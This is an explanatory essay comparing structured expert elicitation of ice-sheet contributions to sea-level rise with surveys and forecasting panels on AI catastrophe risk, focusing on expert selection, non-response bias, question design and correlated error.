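# Structured expert elicitation for climate extremes compared with surveys on AI risk

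## Why climate scientists asked experts about extreme sea-level rise

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities or uncertainty ranges from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when they need a number they can't measure or calculate. Regulators have used it to study accidents at nuclear power plants, volcanologists to assess the hazard on the island of Montserrat, and climate scientists to estimate how far the sea might rise if the ice sheets collapse. Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe also rely on expert opinion, which researchers have gathered mostly through large surveys and forecasting panels. The climate studies and the AI exercises differ in whom they asked, whether they tested those people, and how they combined the answers, all of which affect the resulting estimates.

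### Percentiles, tails and process models

Nobody knows how high the sea will stand in 2100, so a forecast should give a range of values with probabilities, usually written as percentiles. In a study published in 2013, the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk analyst Willy Aspinall asked ice-sheet specialists how much the ice of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level between 2010 and 2100, with warming of about 3.5 °C. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports that their pooled answer had a 5th percentile of 10 cm, a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm, meaning a 5% chance of less than 10 cm and a 5% chance of more than 84 cm.

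The distribution is lopsided. The 95th percentile is 55 cm above the median, while the 5th is only 19 cm below it. Coastal planners care more about the long upper tail, where the unlikely but severe outcomes lie, than about the middle. A city that builds its sea wall for the median rise has a 50% chance of building it too low. Damage would also be much greater at the top end. Bamber and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2 m rise could lead to the loss of 1.79 million square kilometres of land and displace up to 187 million people.

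Climate scientists mostly rely on process models, which compute an outcome from the mechanisms that produce it, to estimate the middle of the distribution. For sea level, these mechanisms include the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers, snowfall and melting on the ice sheets, the flow of ice into the ocean, and the water that people pump from the ground or hold behind dams. Several of these are modelled fairly well. *Sea Level Change* (Church, Clark and colleagues, 2013) is the sea-level chapter of that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It found that modelled expansion, glacier loss and land water storage together explained 65% of the observed rise for 1901–1990 and 90% for 1971–2010. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen,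 Palmer and colleagues, 2022) compared the chapter's projections with measurements for 2007–2018 and found close agreement. A decade of agreement is good evidence about the centre of a forecast, but it provides almost no evidence about a collapse that might begin in 2060.

The flow of the ice sheets is the hard part of sea-level rise to predict, and the ice sheets hold most of the water that could raise the sea. Melting the whole Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by about 7 m. Melting the Antarctic ice sheet would raise it by nearly 60 m, according to *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*.

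### Where the ice-sheet models fell short

Bamber and colleagues attribute the models' poor predictive power to badly understood processes, uncertain boundary conditions and a short record of observations. Boundary conditions are the facts a modeller has to supply at the edges of the model because the model does not compute them, such as the shape and slipperiness of bedrock under kilometres of ice. Satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years when the paper was published. Ice sheets vary naturally over longer periods than that, so a run of heavy losses might be the start of a trend or just natural variation. Glaciologists asked in 2018 were split almost evenly between these two explanations for West Antarctica.

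The models available for the IPCC's 2007 report could not reproduce the glacier acceleration that satellites had already recorded, and the IPCC left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its ranges for sea-level rise. By 2013 modellers could reproduce the retreat of Greenland's main outlet glaciers, but Antarctica remained difficult, largely because of a possible runaway process called marine ice-sheet instability.

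About three-quarters of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on bedrock below sea level. Towards the coast the ice thins until it floats. The place where it lifts off the bed is the grounding line, and the floating part beyond it is an ice shelf. Ice that already floats has a negligible direct effect on sea level when it melts, so the ice sheet's effect on sea level depends on how much ice crosses the grounding line. Thicker ice at the line generally flows out faster. In the theoretical analysis that Church and colleagues cite, ice that is 10% thicker flows out 60% faster. Under much of West Antarctica the bed gets deeper inland. If warm seawater melts the shelf from below and the grounding line retreats a little, the line then sits in deeper water under thicker ice. More ice flows out, which makes the line retreat further, and this continues until the line reaches a stretch of bed that rises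 inland.

An ice shelf that fills a bay can hold this back, because drag along its sides slows the ice behind it. In 2002, the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up over two months. The glaciers that had fed the lost part sped up two- to eightfold, while those behind a surviving part did not change speed. Glaciologists therefore had good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but they could not say when or how fast it might happen. The theory covered steady states and left out shelves in bays. The results of computer simulations of a moving grounding line depended on details of their numerical design. Geological records suggest that West Antarctica has lost its ice several times in the past five million years, but they do not show how fast.

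Marine ice-cliff instability is a newer hypothesis with a different mechanism. An ice shelf breaks up quickly, for instance because meltwater runs into its cracks and forces them open, and leaves a cliff of grounded ice facing the sea. If the cliff is tall enough, the stress in it exceeds the strength of the ice and the face breaks off. If the ice behind is just as tall, the new face breaks off too. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a 2016 model projected up to 1 m of sea-level rise from Antarctica alone by 2100, with cliffs beginning to fail at 80 m above the water. The same modellers later cut that projection to about 0.35 m. Nobody has directly observed the process, and every projection that included it had come from that one model.

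Morlighem and colleagues then put a more physically based rule for cliff failure into three separate ice-sheet models. They removed the whole floating shelf of Thwaites Glacier, a large and fast-changing outlet in West Antarctica, all at once and ran the models forward for a century. The ice front stayed where it was. Without its shelf the glacier sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff, and cliffs would have had to crumble 25 times faster to start a runaway retreat. Their rule probably understates how easily cliffs fail, as they acknowledge, and the result doesn't rule out the older grounding-line instability. Still, it considerably weakens the case for the most extreme projections. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* shows how much those projections depended on cliff failure. Most of the models it surveys give a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica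 by 2200 under the highest emissions, while the one with failing cliffs gives 5 m.

Better models have not closed the gap since. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* summarises a large comparison in which estimates of Antarctica's effect on sea level by 2100 under high emissions ranged from a fall of 7.6 cm to a rise of 30 cm. In October 2026, glaciologists at the University of California, Irvine and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory allowed for warm seawater reaching a larger area beneath Thwaites Glacier, which doubled its projected contribution by 2100 to as much as 30 mm (UC Irvine, 2026). Three centimetres is not a catastrophe, but the estimate for Antarctica's most closely watched glacier doubled because of one process that earlier models had handled differently, which should lower confidence that the remaining omissions are small.

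### What the IPCC published in 2013

Church and colleagues projected that sea level would rise by 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100 under the highest of four emissions scenarios. They called that range "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. Slangen and colleagues explain that the range came from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the process models. Church and colleagues treated these as the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the actual rise, because the models might share faults that their spread does not reveal. This increased the estimated chance of a rise above 0.98 m from 5% to roughly 17%.

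They did not say how that top sixth of the probability was distributed. Nearly all of it could lie just above a metre, or much of it could lie near two metres. They said that only the collapse of marine parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea substantially above the likely range this century, and they had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre. They gave no probability for such a collapse, saying they could not estimate one reliably.

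Researchers had tried other ways to estimate extreme rise. Some fitted a curve to past temperature and sea level without modeling the mechanisms, and several of these fits gave a median and a 95th percentile about twice as high as the process models did. Church and colleagues had low confidence in them. Changes in ice flow had contributed little to sea-level rise in the twentieth century, so a curve fitted to that century could hardly contain information about a collapse. Others studied how fast glaciers could physically move and concluded that a rise of more than 2 m by 2100 was untenable, but they could not derive a probability from this physical limit. High-end values in the literature ranged from 1.15 m to 2.4 m. Experts call this situation deep uncertainty, in which specialists do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probability distribution.

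The IPCC's authors also had Bamber and Aspinall's elicitation, with its 95th percentile of 84 cm from the ice sheets alone, but decided against using it. Slangen and colleagues explain that the experts' reasoning was undocumented, so nobody could trace the figures back to physical evidence. The chapter's authors also took the wide spread of the experts' answers as a sign that there was no consensus on the probability of a collapse. Two years later, in Clark (2015), four of them still had low confidence in conclusions based on elicitation.

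The complaint about undocumented reasoning seems fair, and organisers can fix it. The complaint about spread is weaker. If the uncertainty really is wide, well-informed people should give wide and differing ranges, and a planner would want to know that. Bamber and colleagues argue that ignoring the tail and considering only the likely range will probably lead people to misjudge the true risks. Their study put the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above 2 m under strong warming.

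### From reactor safety to ice sheets

Other fields had long used the method that the IPCC set aside. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, date the first attempt to standardise it to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned experts and opened the process to scientific review. The commission found that experts disagreed widely, which left it with the problems of how to check and combine their answers. The field has worked on both ever since. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed scoring experts against data. This idea underlies what is now the classical model, in which analysts weight experts by their performance on questions with known answers.

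Before European nuclear regulators adopted Cooke's method for studying the consequences of reactor accidents, they required two teams to run the elicitation in parallel, using the same protocol but different experts. Bamber and colleagues note that the two sets of results agreed closely. On Montserrat, volcanologists repeated one elicitation more than seventy times over 14 years as the volcano changed.

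Climate researchers began using elicitation in the 1990s. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 US climate scientists on topics including climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published 43 scientists' probability estimates for several tipping points, large changes in the climate system that may be hard to reverse once they start. Bamber and Aspinall then used Cooke's scoring in an elicitation about the ice sheets.

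Colson and Cooke observe that analysts rarely check expert judgments against the quantities of interest, because analysts consult experts when those quantities are unknown. Committees and pundits instead ask the public to trust their credentials.

### Surveys, panels and structured expert judgment

Formal elicitation involves more than asking one specialist for a best guess or canvassing a few colleagues. Formal procedures also differ greatly from one another.

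In an opinion survey, the organisers send the same questionnaire to many people, who answer alone and usually only once. The organisers then report the median or mean answer. Surveys cost little per respondent, can reach thousands of people, and give a good picture of what a profession believes. Respondents' occupations are most of the evidence that they can judge the subject.

In a forecasting panel, fewer people do more work. Members may spend weeks on their forecasts or return for new rounds over several years, and in some designs they read one another's arguments and revise. If some questions concern the near future, the organisers can later check those answers against events, though perhaps long after publishing the forecasts that matter most.

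In structured expert judgment, a small group of specialists first answers test questions from their own field whose true values the analysts know or will soon know. The analysts score the answers and can use the scores as weights when they combine the group's judgments on the real questions. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, say this test distinguishes the method from "basic opinion polling". They add that it helps identify people who can quantify their own uncertainty, who are not always the people with the highest scientific reputations. Structured expert judgment is also an attempt to estimate what the ice will do, while a survey of glaciologists describes what they believe.

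### The same gap in AI risk

People estimating the risk of catastrophe from AI have less to work with than glaciologists, who disagree about ice cliffs and grounding lines but share the equations of ice flow and a growing body of measurements. No accepted process model links the capabilities of AI systems to a catastrophe. Such a model would have to include what developers release, how the systems then behave, what people use them for and how governments respond, and there are no agreed equations for any of those links. The published probabilities of an AI catastrophe therefore come from asking people.

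Colson and Cooke describe the ideal target for expert judgment as something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They see no use for it where a field lacks relevant expertise and related measurements (their example is the behaviour of a god), and they pass on a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Sea level fits the ideal well, at least for a given amount of warming, whereas an AI catastrophe depends on human behaviour at every stage. Ice-sheet collapse is still an imperfect case. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it is hard to test experts properly on events nobody has observed, and that experts facing uncertainty tend to be overconfident, even physicists estimating the speed of light.

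Governments and companies still need a number, because they will act on some view of the risk. Without formal elicitation, that view will be informal and harder to check.

The comparison draws mostly on four exercises. In the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation, 22 glaciologists attended two-day workshops in Washington or near London and gave uncertainty ranges for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level. Bamber and colleagues published the results in 2019. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts used a questionnaire, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), to ask published AI researchers about future capabilities and their consequences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments) forecast and argued about threats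 to humanity. Since 2025, the same institute has repeatedly surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about the progress and effects of AI.

All four can be judged by the same steps, roughly in the order in which an organiser meets them:

1. Experts: whom the organisers invited, and who agreed to take part.
2. Questions: whether they were precise enough for two people to mean the same thing by an answer.
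3. Discussion: what the participants heard from one another before they settled on their figures.
4. Scoring: whether anyone tested them on questions with known answers.
5. Combination: how many answers became one, and whose counted for more.
6. Dependence: whether the organisers asked how likely several extremes are to arrive together.
7. Reporting: how much of the distribution, and of the reasoning behind it, reached the people who had to use it.

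## Choosing the experts and getting them to answer

Of the 31 people invited to the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation, 22 took part. About 20,000 people were emailed the 2023 ESPAI survey, and 2,778 answered. The people who answer a survey should resemble those who don't, because the survey describes the profession. Panel members estimate the quantity itself, so it doesn't matter much if they are unlike the rest of their profession.

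### A panel of 22 glaciologists

Bamber and colleagues looked for scientists actively studying ice sheets, judging by their publications over roughly the previous five years and their work on large projects, such as the European Union's Ice2Sea, NASA's SeaRISE and comparisons of ice-sheet models. They tried to balance age, gender and specialism, and avoided inviting several people from one research group. Colleagues who use the same model are likely to make the same errors, so a second member of a group usually adds less than an outsider would.

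Thirteen experts working in North America met in Washington in January 2018, and nine from Europe met near London in February. The organisers had invited nine others, of whom four could not attend and five did not want to. A participation rate of 71% would be high for a survey, but it means less here because the organisers picked the 31 names and another team might have picked differently. They published the names of everyone who took part, so other glaciologists can judge the choice. The Washington panel included Rob DeConto, for instance, a co-author of the ice-cliff model behind the highest Antarctic projections.

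The organisers had a rule of thumb from earlier elicitations that a panel needs at least about six experts, and that beyond 20 each extra person does little to improve the pooled answer. A panel of three could easily lack anyone who knows East Antarctica well, and one badly mistaken member would have a lot of influence. A panel of 20 probably already represents most of the field's models and schools of thought. Time is also a constraint, because just answering the questions took each glaciologist six to eight hours.

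### Twenty thousand invitations

AI Impacts used a rule to define its experts instead of picking them one by one. Its 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was open to anyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 and wrote to them all. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 2,778 people answered from the remaining 18,459, a response rate of 15%.

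The rule leaves organisers almost no room to favour people whose views they like, which is an advantage over a hand-picked panel. It also makes every co-author of every paper eligible, whether they study the dangers of AI or work on faster image recognition.

Other rounds were smaller. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) lists 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, because another survey was using the other half, and 17% of them answered. The 2024 round, published in 2026, had 1,580 respondents, again researchers who had published at top AI venues. The announcement doesn't give the number invited. If AI Impacts wrote to at least as many people as in 2023, the response rate fell to 9% or less.

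Rates like these are normal for large surveys of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists of more than 20,000. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, compares it with a 2025 survey of AI researchers that was 50% larger and had a response rate of 4%. But even with a normal response rate, the result misdescribes the profession if the 85% who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

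### The people who did not answer

This problem is called non-response bias. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, raised it. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. The ESPAI team had expected this objection and taken several precautions.

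The organisers kept the invitation vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. It included some of their names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a recipient could have worked out more. In 2022, Grace had tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for work on AI risk, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

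The team also offered people $50 to complete the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, 5% of the list got this offer and another 5% were offered nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment should attract people who find the subject dull as well as those who find it urgent.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. It is therefore unlikely that many sceptics left in irritation in 2023 when they reached the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire but answered nothing. They could look at up to three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Roughly 15,000 people never opened it, and drop-out rates provide no information about them.

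To compare respondents with non-respondents, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

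These gaps probably had little effect on the risk figures, because the groups mostly gave similar answers. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The main exception was people who had studied in Asia, whose median was 10%. Including more of them would have slightly raised the sample's overall level of concern.

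The most persuasive check concerns people with no evident stake in the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median was still 5%, so a high response rate among safety campaigners can't explain that figure.

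ESPAI's median stays the same when one keeps only the respondents who have thought least about the question, which makes it hard to say what knowledge the median reflects. Bamber and colleagues would never have invited a glaciologist who couldn't remember thinking about ice-sheet collapse. ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9%. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which.

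None of the checks can detect researchers who share the respondents' recorded characteristics but hold different opinions. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined, and twelve out of tens of thousands did so. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

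A moderate difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to move the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If only 48% of the 85% who didn't respond would have given at least a 5% chance too, the share across everyone contacted would be just under half, and the median would fall below 5%. A gap of ten percentage points between people who answer a survey about the future of AI and people who ignore it seems quite plausible.

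An earlier survey gives some support to this suspicion. Grace and colleagues report that in 2019 another team wrote to 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 answered. Their median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. ESPAI's median on that question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain the difference. But even 2% is not negligible. For the profession's true median to be negligible, the people who didn't answer would have to be very different from those who did, and nothing in the comparisons suggests that.

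AI Impacts accepts that it could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. A smaller survey might also work better. The organisers could draw 4,000 names at random, offer $100 each and follow up with people who didn't respond. If 1,400 people answered, the rewards would cost about the same as 2,778 payments of $50, and the 35% response rate would leave much less room for hidden differences between respondents and non-respondents.

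### Climate scientists also run broad surveys

Climate research also has surveys like ESPAI. Benjamin Horton and colleagues published two, in 2014 and 2020, that asked sea-level specialists how far the sea would rise by 2100 and 2300. They also recruited by publication record, but with a stricter rule than ESPAI's, inviting people with at least six peer-reviewed papers on sea level in about five years. Ninety people answered the earlier survey and 106 the later one. The researchers did not score respondents on questions with known answers, and they weighted every response equally.

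Horton's 2020 survey gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.32 m for sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions. Bamber and colleagues combined their glaciologists' answers with projections for the other sources of sea-level rise and got a likely range of 0.79 to 1.74 m for a similar amount of warming. Horton's respondents studied sea level in general, while Bamber's specialised in ice, but recruitment can't account for the whole gap because the two teams also asked different questions and combined the answers differently. Bamber's small, tested panel and Horton's broad, untested survey were used within a few years of each other to study the same rise in sea level, so the subject doesn't determine the method.

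### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

Glaciologists were an obvious choice in 2018 partly because Bamber and colleagues had limited the problem to what glaciologists study. The organisers specified two paths of warming, reaching 2 °C and 5 °C, so nobody had to predict how strongly the climate would respond to emissions. The experts had to judge only how snowfall, melting and ice flow would change. No single profession studies everything that an AI catastrophe would depend on.

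The people who build AI models know most about how the technology works. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that will affect the outcome. AI researchers also disagree with one another. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier laboratories.

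Staff at AI laboratories see unreleased systems, which is a reason to seek their views, but their careers and often their money are tied to the success of those systems. Relatively few ESPAI respondents work in industry, and selecting respondents by publication venue gives no extra weight to the few who work on the most advanced models.

Safety researchers have spent the most time on how AI might go badly wrong. Economists know more about how quickly businesses adopt a technology and how that affects workers. Superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, and they earned their records mostly by forecasting events that were soon enough to check.

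Some organisers have therefore selected experts by their experience with risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and see summaries of the group's views in between. Its 272 participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a safety organisation, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A policy adviser with no technical publications could meet these criteria, while a university researcher who worked only on image recognition would usually qualify for ESPAI but not for this study.

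The Forecasting Research Institute recruited both superforecasters and specialists for its tournament, the XPT. According to Grace and colleagues, the participants who forecast human extinction from AI included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. The superforecasters' median estimate was about an eighth of the AI specialists'. A single figure for all participants would have depended heavily on how many of each group the institute recruited.

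LEAP's experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, and it reports the groups separately, which seems wise. In the spring 2026 round, described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expected this advance sooner than the experts did, even though they were more doubtful than the specialists about extinction.

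### How selection moves the answer

In February 2026, ahead of an invitation-only summit, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times ESPAI's, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not just AI, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. The organisers had invited people who work on preventing such catastrophes, and few people take up that work if they think the risk is tiny. The published results also left out anyone who did not agree to share their answers, and the organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards concern.

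Surveys of non-experts can show this effect too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, they answered an adapted version of an ESPAI question by choosing a range, and the median answer was 40–60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable with ESPAI's, because the wording and answer format differed and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

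Selection can also skew surveys toward optimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who expected AI to end in disaster might well have chosen another career. The 25% from safety leaders is good evidence of what they believe but weak evidence that the risk is 25%. ESPAI's 5% has the same weakness, because the choice to build AI also reflects a person's views about it.

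Selection affects glaciologists too, since a person who has spent years modelling the collapse of West Antarctica presumably thinks it might happen. Bamber and colleagues partly addressed this with test questions. Unlike a larger sample, these can show whether a worried expert is overconfident or reliable.

### Sampling error and shared error

A large sample does reduce sampling error. If AI Impacts had happened to reach a different few thousand willing researchers, the median would have been slightly different. This error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents. Grace and colleagues point out that the average forecast had a narrower confidence interval in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because the researchers' forecasts had moved closer together.

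Shared error does not shrink in this way. Experts who read the same papers and use the same models can all be wrong in the same direction. To see how much this matters, suppose that each expert's estimate has a typical error of 1, in whatever units the question uses, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n experts is then

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

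If the experts' errors are independent, ρ is zero, and the typical error falls to 0.22 with 20 experts and 0.02 with 2,778. If ρ is 0.3, the typical error is 0.65 with six experts, 0.58 with 20 and 0.55 with 2,778. Adding more people would hardly help, because the error can't fall below the square root of 0.3, which is about 0.55. The true correlation among AI researchers or glaciologists is unknown, but any substantial value gives the same pattern. This pattern may well explain why organisers of elicitations have found so little benefit in going beyond 20 experts.

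*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case of polling respondents who are not independent. It reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to an ESPAI question, and cautions that these are not independent judgments, since the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Another thousand models would add almost no information. Human researchers are more varied, but they read much of the same material, and ESPAI's earlier results received wide attention, so some respondents in later rounds may have repeated a number they saw in the news.

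The 2018 panel probably had a shared error of its own. Bamber and colleagues think their experts' high estimates partly reflected recent work on ice-cliff instability, the single-model result that Morlighem and colleagues later challenged. If the challenge is right, most glaciologists on a panel of 200 in early 2018 would still have erred in the same direction.

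## Writing questions that experts can answer

Four months before the first workshop, Bamber and colleagues sent the glaciologists a briefing note with a sample question. It concerned a world 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. At the workshops the organisers asked about 2 °C and 5 °C instead. For Greenland in the hotter case, one of the questions amounts to this:

> Suppose that in 2100 the global average temperature is 5 °C above its pre-industrial level. How many millimetres will runoff from Greenland have added to sea level by then, relative to 2000–2010? 5% value: ___ 95% value: ___ 50% value: ___

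Runoff is meltwater that drains off the ice sheet instead of refreezing in the snow. An expert with a 90% range of 20 to 300 mm and a median of 100 mm would write 20, 300 and 100 in the three blanks.

### Why the ice-sheet question looks like this

The answer to a question about how much Greenland's ice loss will raise sea level by 2100 is a physical quantity. Nobody can measure it until then, but two glaciologists who write "100 mm" mean the same amount of water, and both can compare their figure with measurements of Greenland's current ice loss.

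The question also covers only one process. An ice sheet gains water through snowfall (accumulation) and loses it through runoff and discharge, the flow of ice across the grounding line. Its contribution to sea level is runoff plus discharge minus accumulation. Experts answered for all three processes on three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica), at two levels of warming and four dates. That makes 72 quantities with three numbers each, or 216 numbers per expert. Answering for each process separately is tedious, but people are bad at adding uncertain quantities in their heads, and a computer can combine the answers.

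Choosing a baseline took a lot of discussion at the workshops. In 2000–2010 Greenland was already adding 0.56 mm a year to sea level, West Antarctica 0.20 mm and East Antarctica nothing. If one expert reported everything Greenland would add by 2100 and another reported only what it would add beyond its 2000–2010 rate, their answers would differ by 56 mm even if they expected the same future. The group agreed to report changes from the 2000–2010 rate, and the organisers added the baseline back afterwards. Adding it back raised the pooled median for the three ice sheets together at 5 °C from 43 cm to the published 51 cm.

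The fixed temperatures kept climate sensitivity out of the answers. In Bamber and Aspinall's earlier elicitation, the warming of 3.5 °C was itself a matter of the experts' judgement, which is one reason the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Because the fixed temperatures were global averages and the poles don't warm at the same rate as the rest of the planet, the organisers asked the experts to write down what multiple of global warming they had assumed for each pole.

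Fixing the temperature in a question makes the answer conditional. A planner learns what the ice might do at 5 °C, but has to get an estimate of how likely 5 °C is from someone else.

Asking for three percentiles shows how sure an expert is. In the briefing note's example, the best estimate of a glacier's contribution by 2100 is 0.2 mm, with a 90% range from −3 mm to +6 mm. Someone who saw only the best estimate would conclude that the glacier hardly matters. Percentiles are also easier to test than best guesses, because about one in 20 true values should fall above a good expert's 95th percentiles.

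The median comes last in the sample question. Bamber and colleagues don't explain the order, but it is a common precaution, because people who write down a best guess first tend to stay close to it and give a range that is too narrow.

### How glaciologists still misread it

Bamber and colleagues excluded the answers of two of the 22 experts. One of the Europeans had used concepts of accumulation, runoff and discharge that differed from the questionnaire's, and confirmed this when the organisers asked. One of the Americans had misread the baseline values, which shifted that expert's ranges systematically away from everyone else's. The organisers had no chance to correct these errors in time.

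Another problem emerged only at the second workshop. The questionnaire asked for changes in discharge that would contribute to sea-level rise, but it defined discharge as the flow of ice across the grounding line. Where the bed lies below sea level, only part of this flow raises sea level. If the bed is 1,000 m down, ice needs to be about 1,120 m thick to rest on it. When a column 1,500 m thick flows into the ocean, only the top 380 m adds to sea level, because seawater fills the space that the rest leaves behind. An expert who counted the whole column would overstate the effect almost fourfold.

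The organisers asked all 22 experts which amount they had used, and four had counted the total. One of the four carried a lot of weight in the final result because they had scored well on the test questions, so the organisers converted that expert's Antarctic figures using a ratio from an ice-sheet model.

Between four and six of the 22 specialists answered a different question from the one the organisers intended, even though they had written definitions in front of them and the people who wrote those definitions were in the room. Bamber and colleagues could find and mostly correct the resulting errors because they had only 22 people to ask.

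AI Impacts can't do that with thousands of respondents, but it does test its wording beforehand. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace says that volunteers take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means. Some errors got through anyway. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 196 people had given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened within 20 years has also happened within 50. The team deleted those answers. They also suspected that people had misunderstood a question about what would have happened if AI research had received half as much funding, computing power and so on, because so many answered 0% or 100%. These mistakes were visible in the data, but a respondent who misunderstands "disempowerment" still gives a normal-looking percentage.

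### What ESPAI asks about catastrophe

ESPAI includes two kinds of question about catastrophe. In one, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will eventually exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on the next survey's result, lists the five. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. The three in between are good overall, roughly neutral and bad overall.

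The other question asks directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has three variants, and each respondent gets one at random. The variants concern future AI advances causing this outcome, future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years, and human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it. These are the medians for the first three rounds, with a dash where AI Impacts did not ask the question:

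| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | – | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | – | 10% | 10% |

The 2024 round was published in 2026. AI Impacts' announcement gives no medians, but it summarizes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates have presumably moved closer again.

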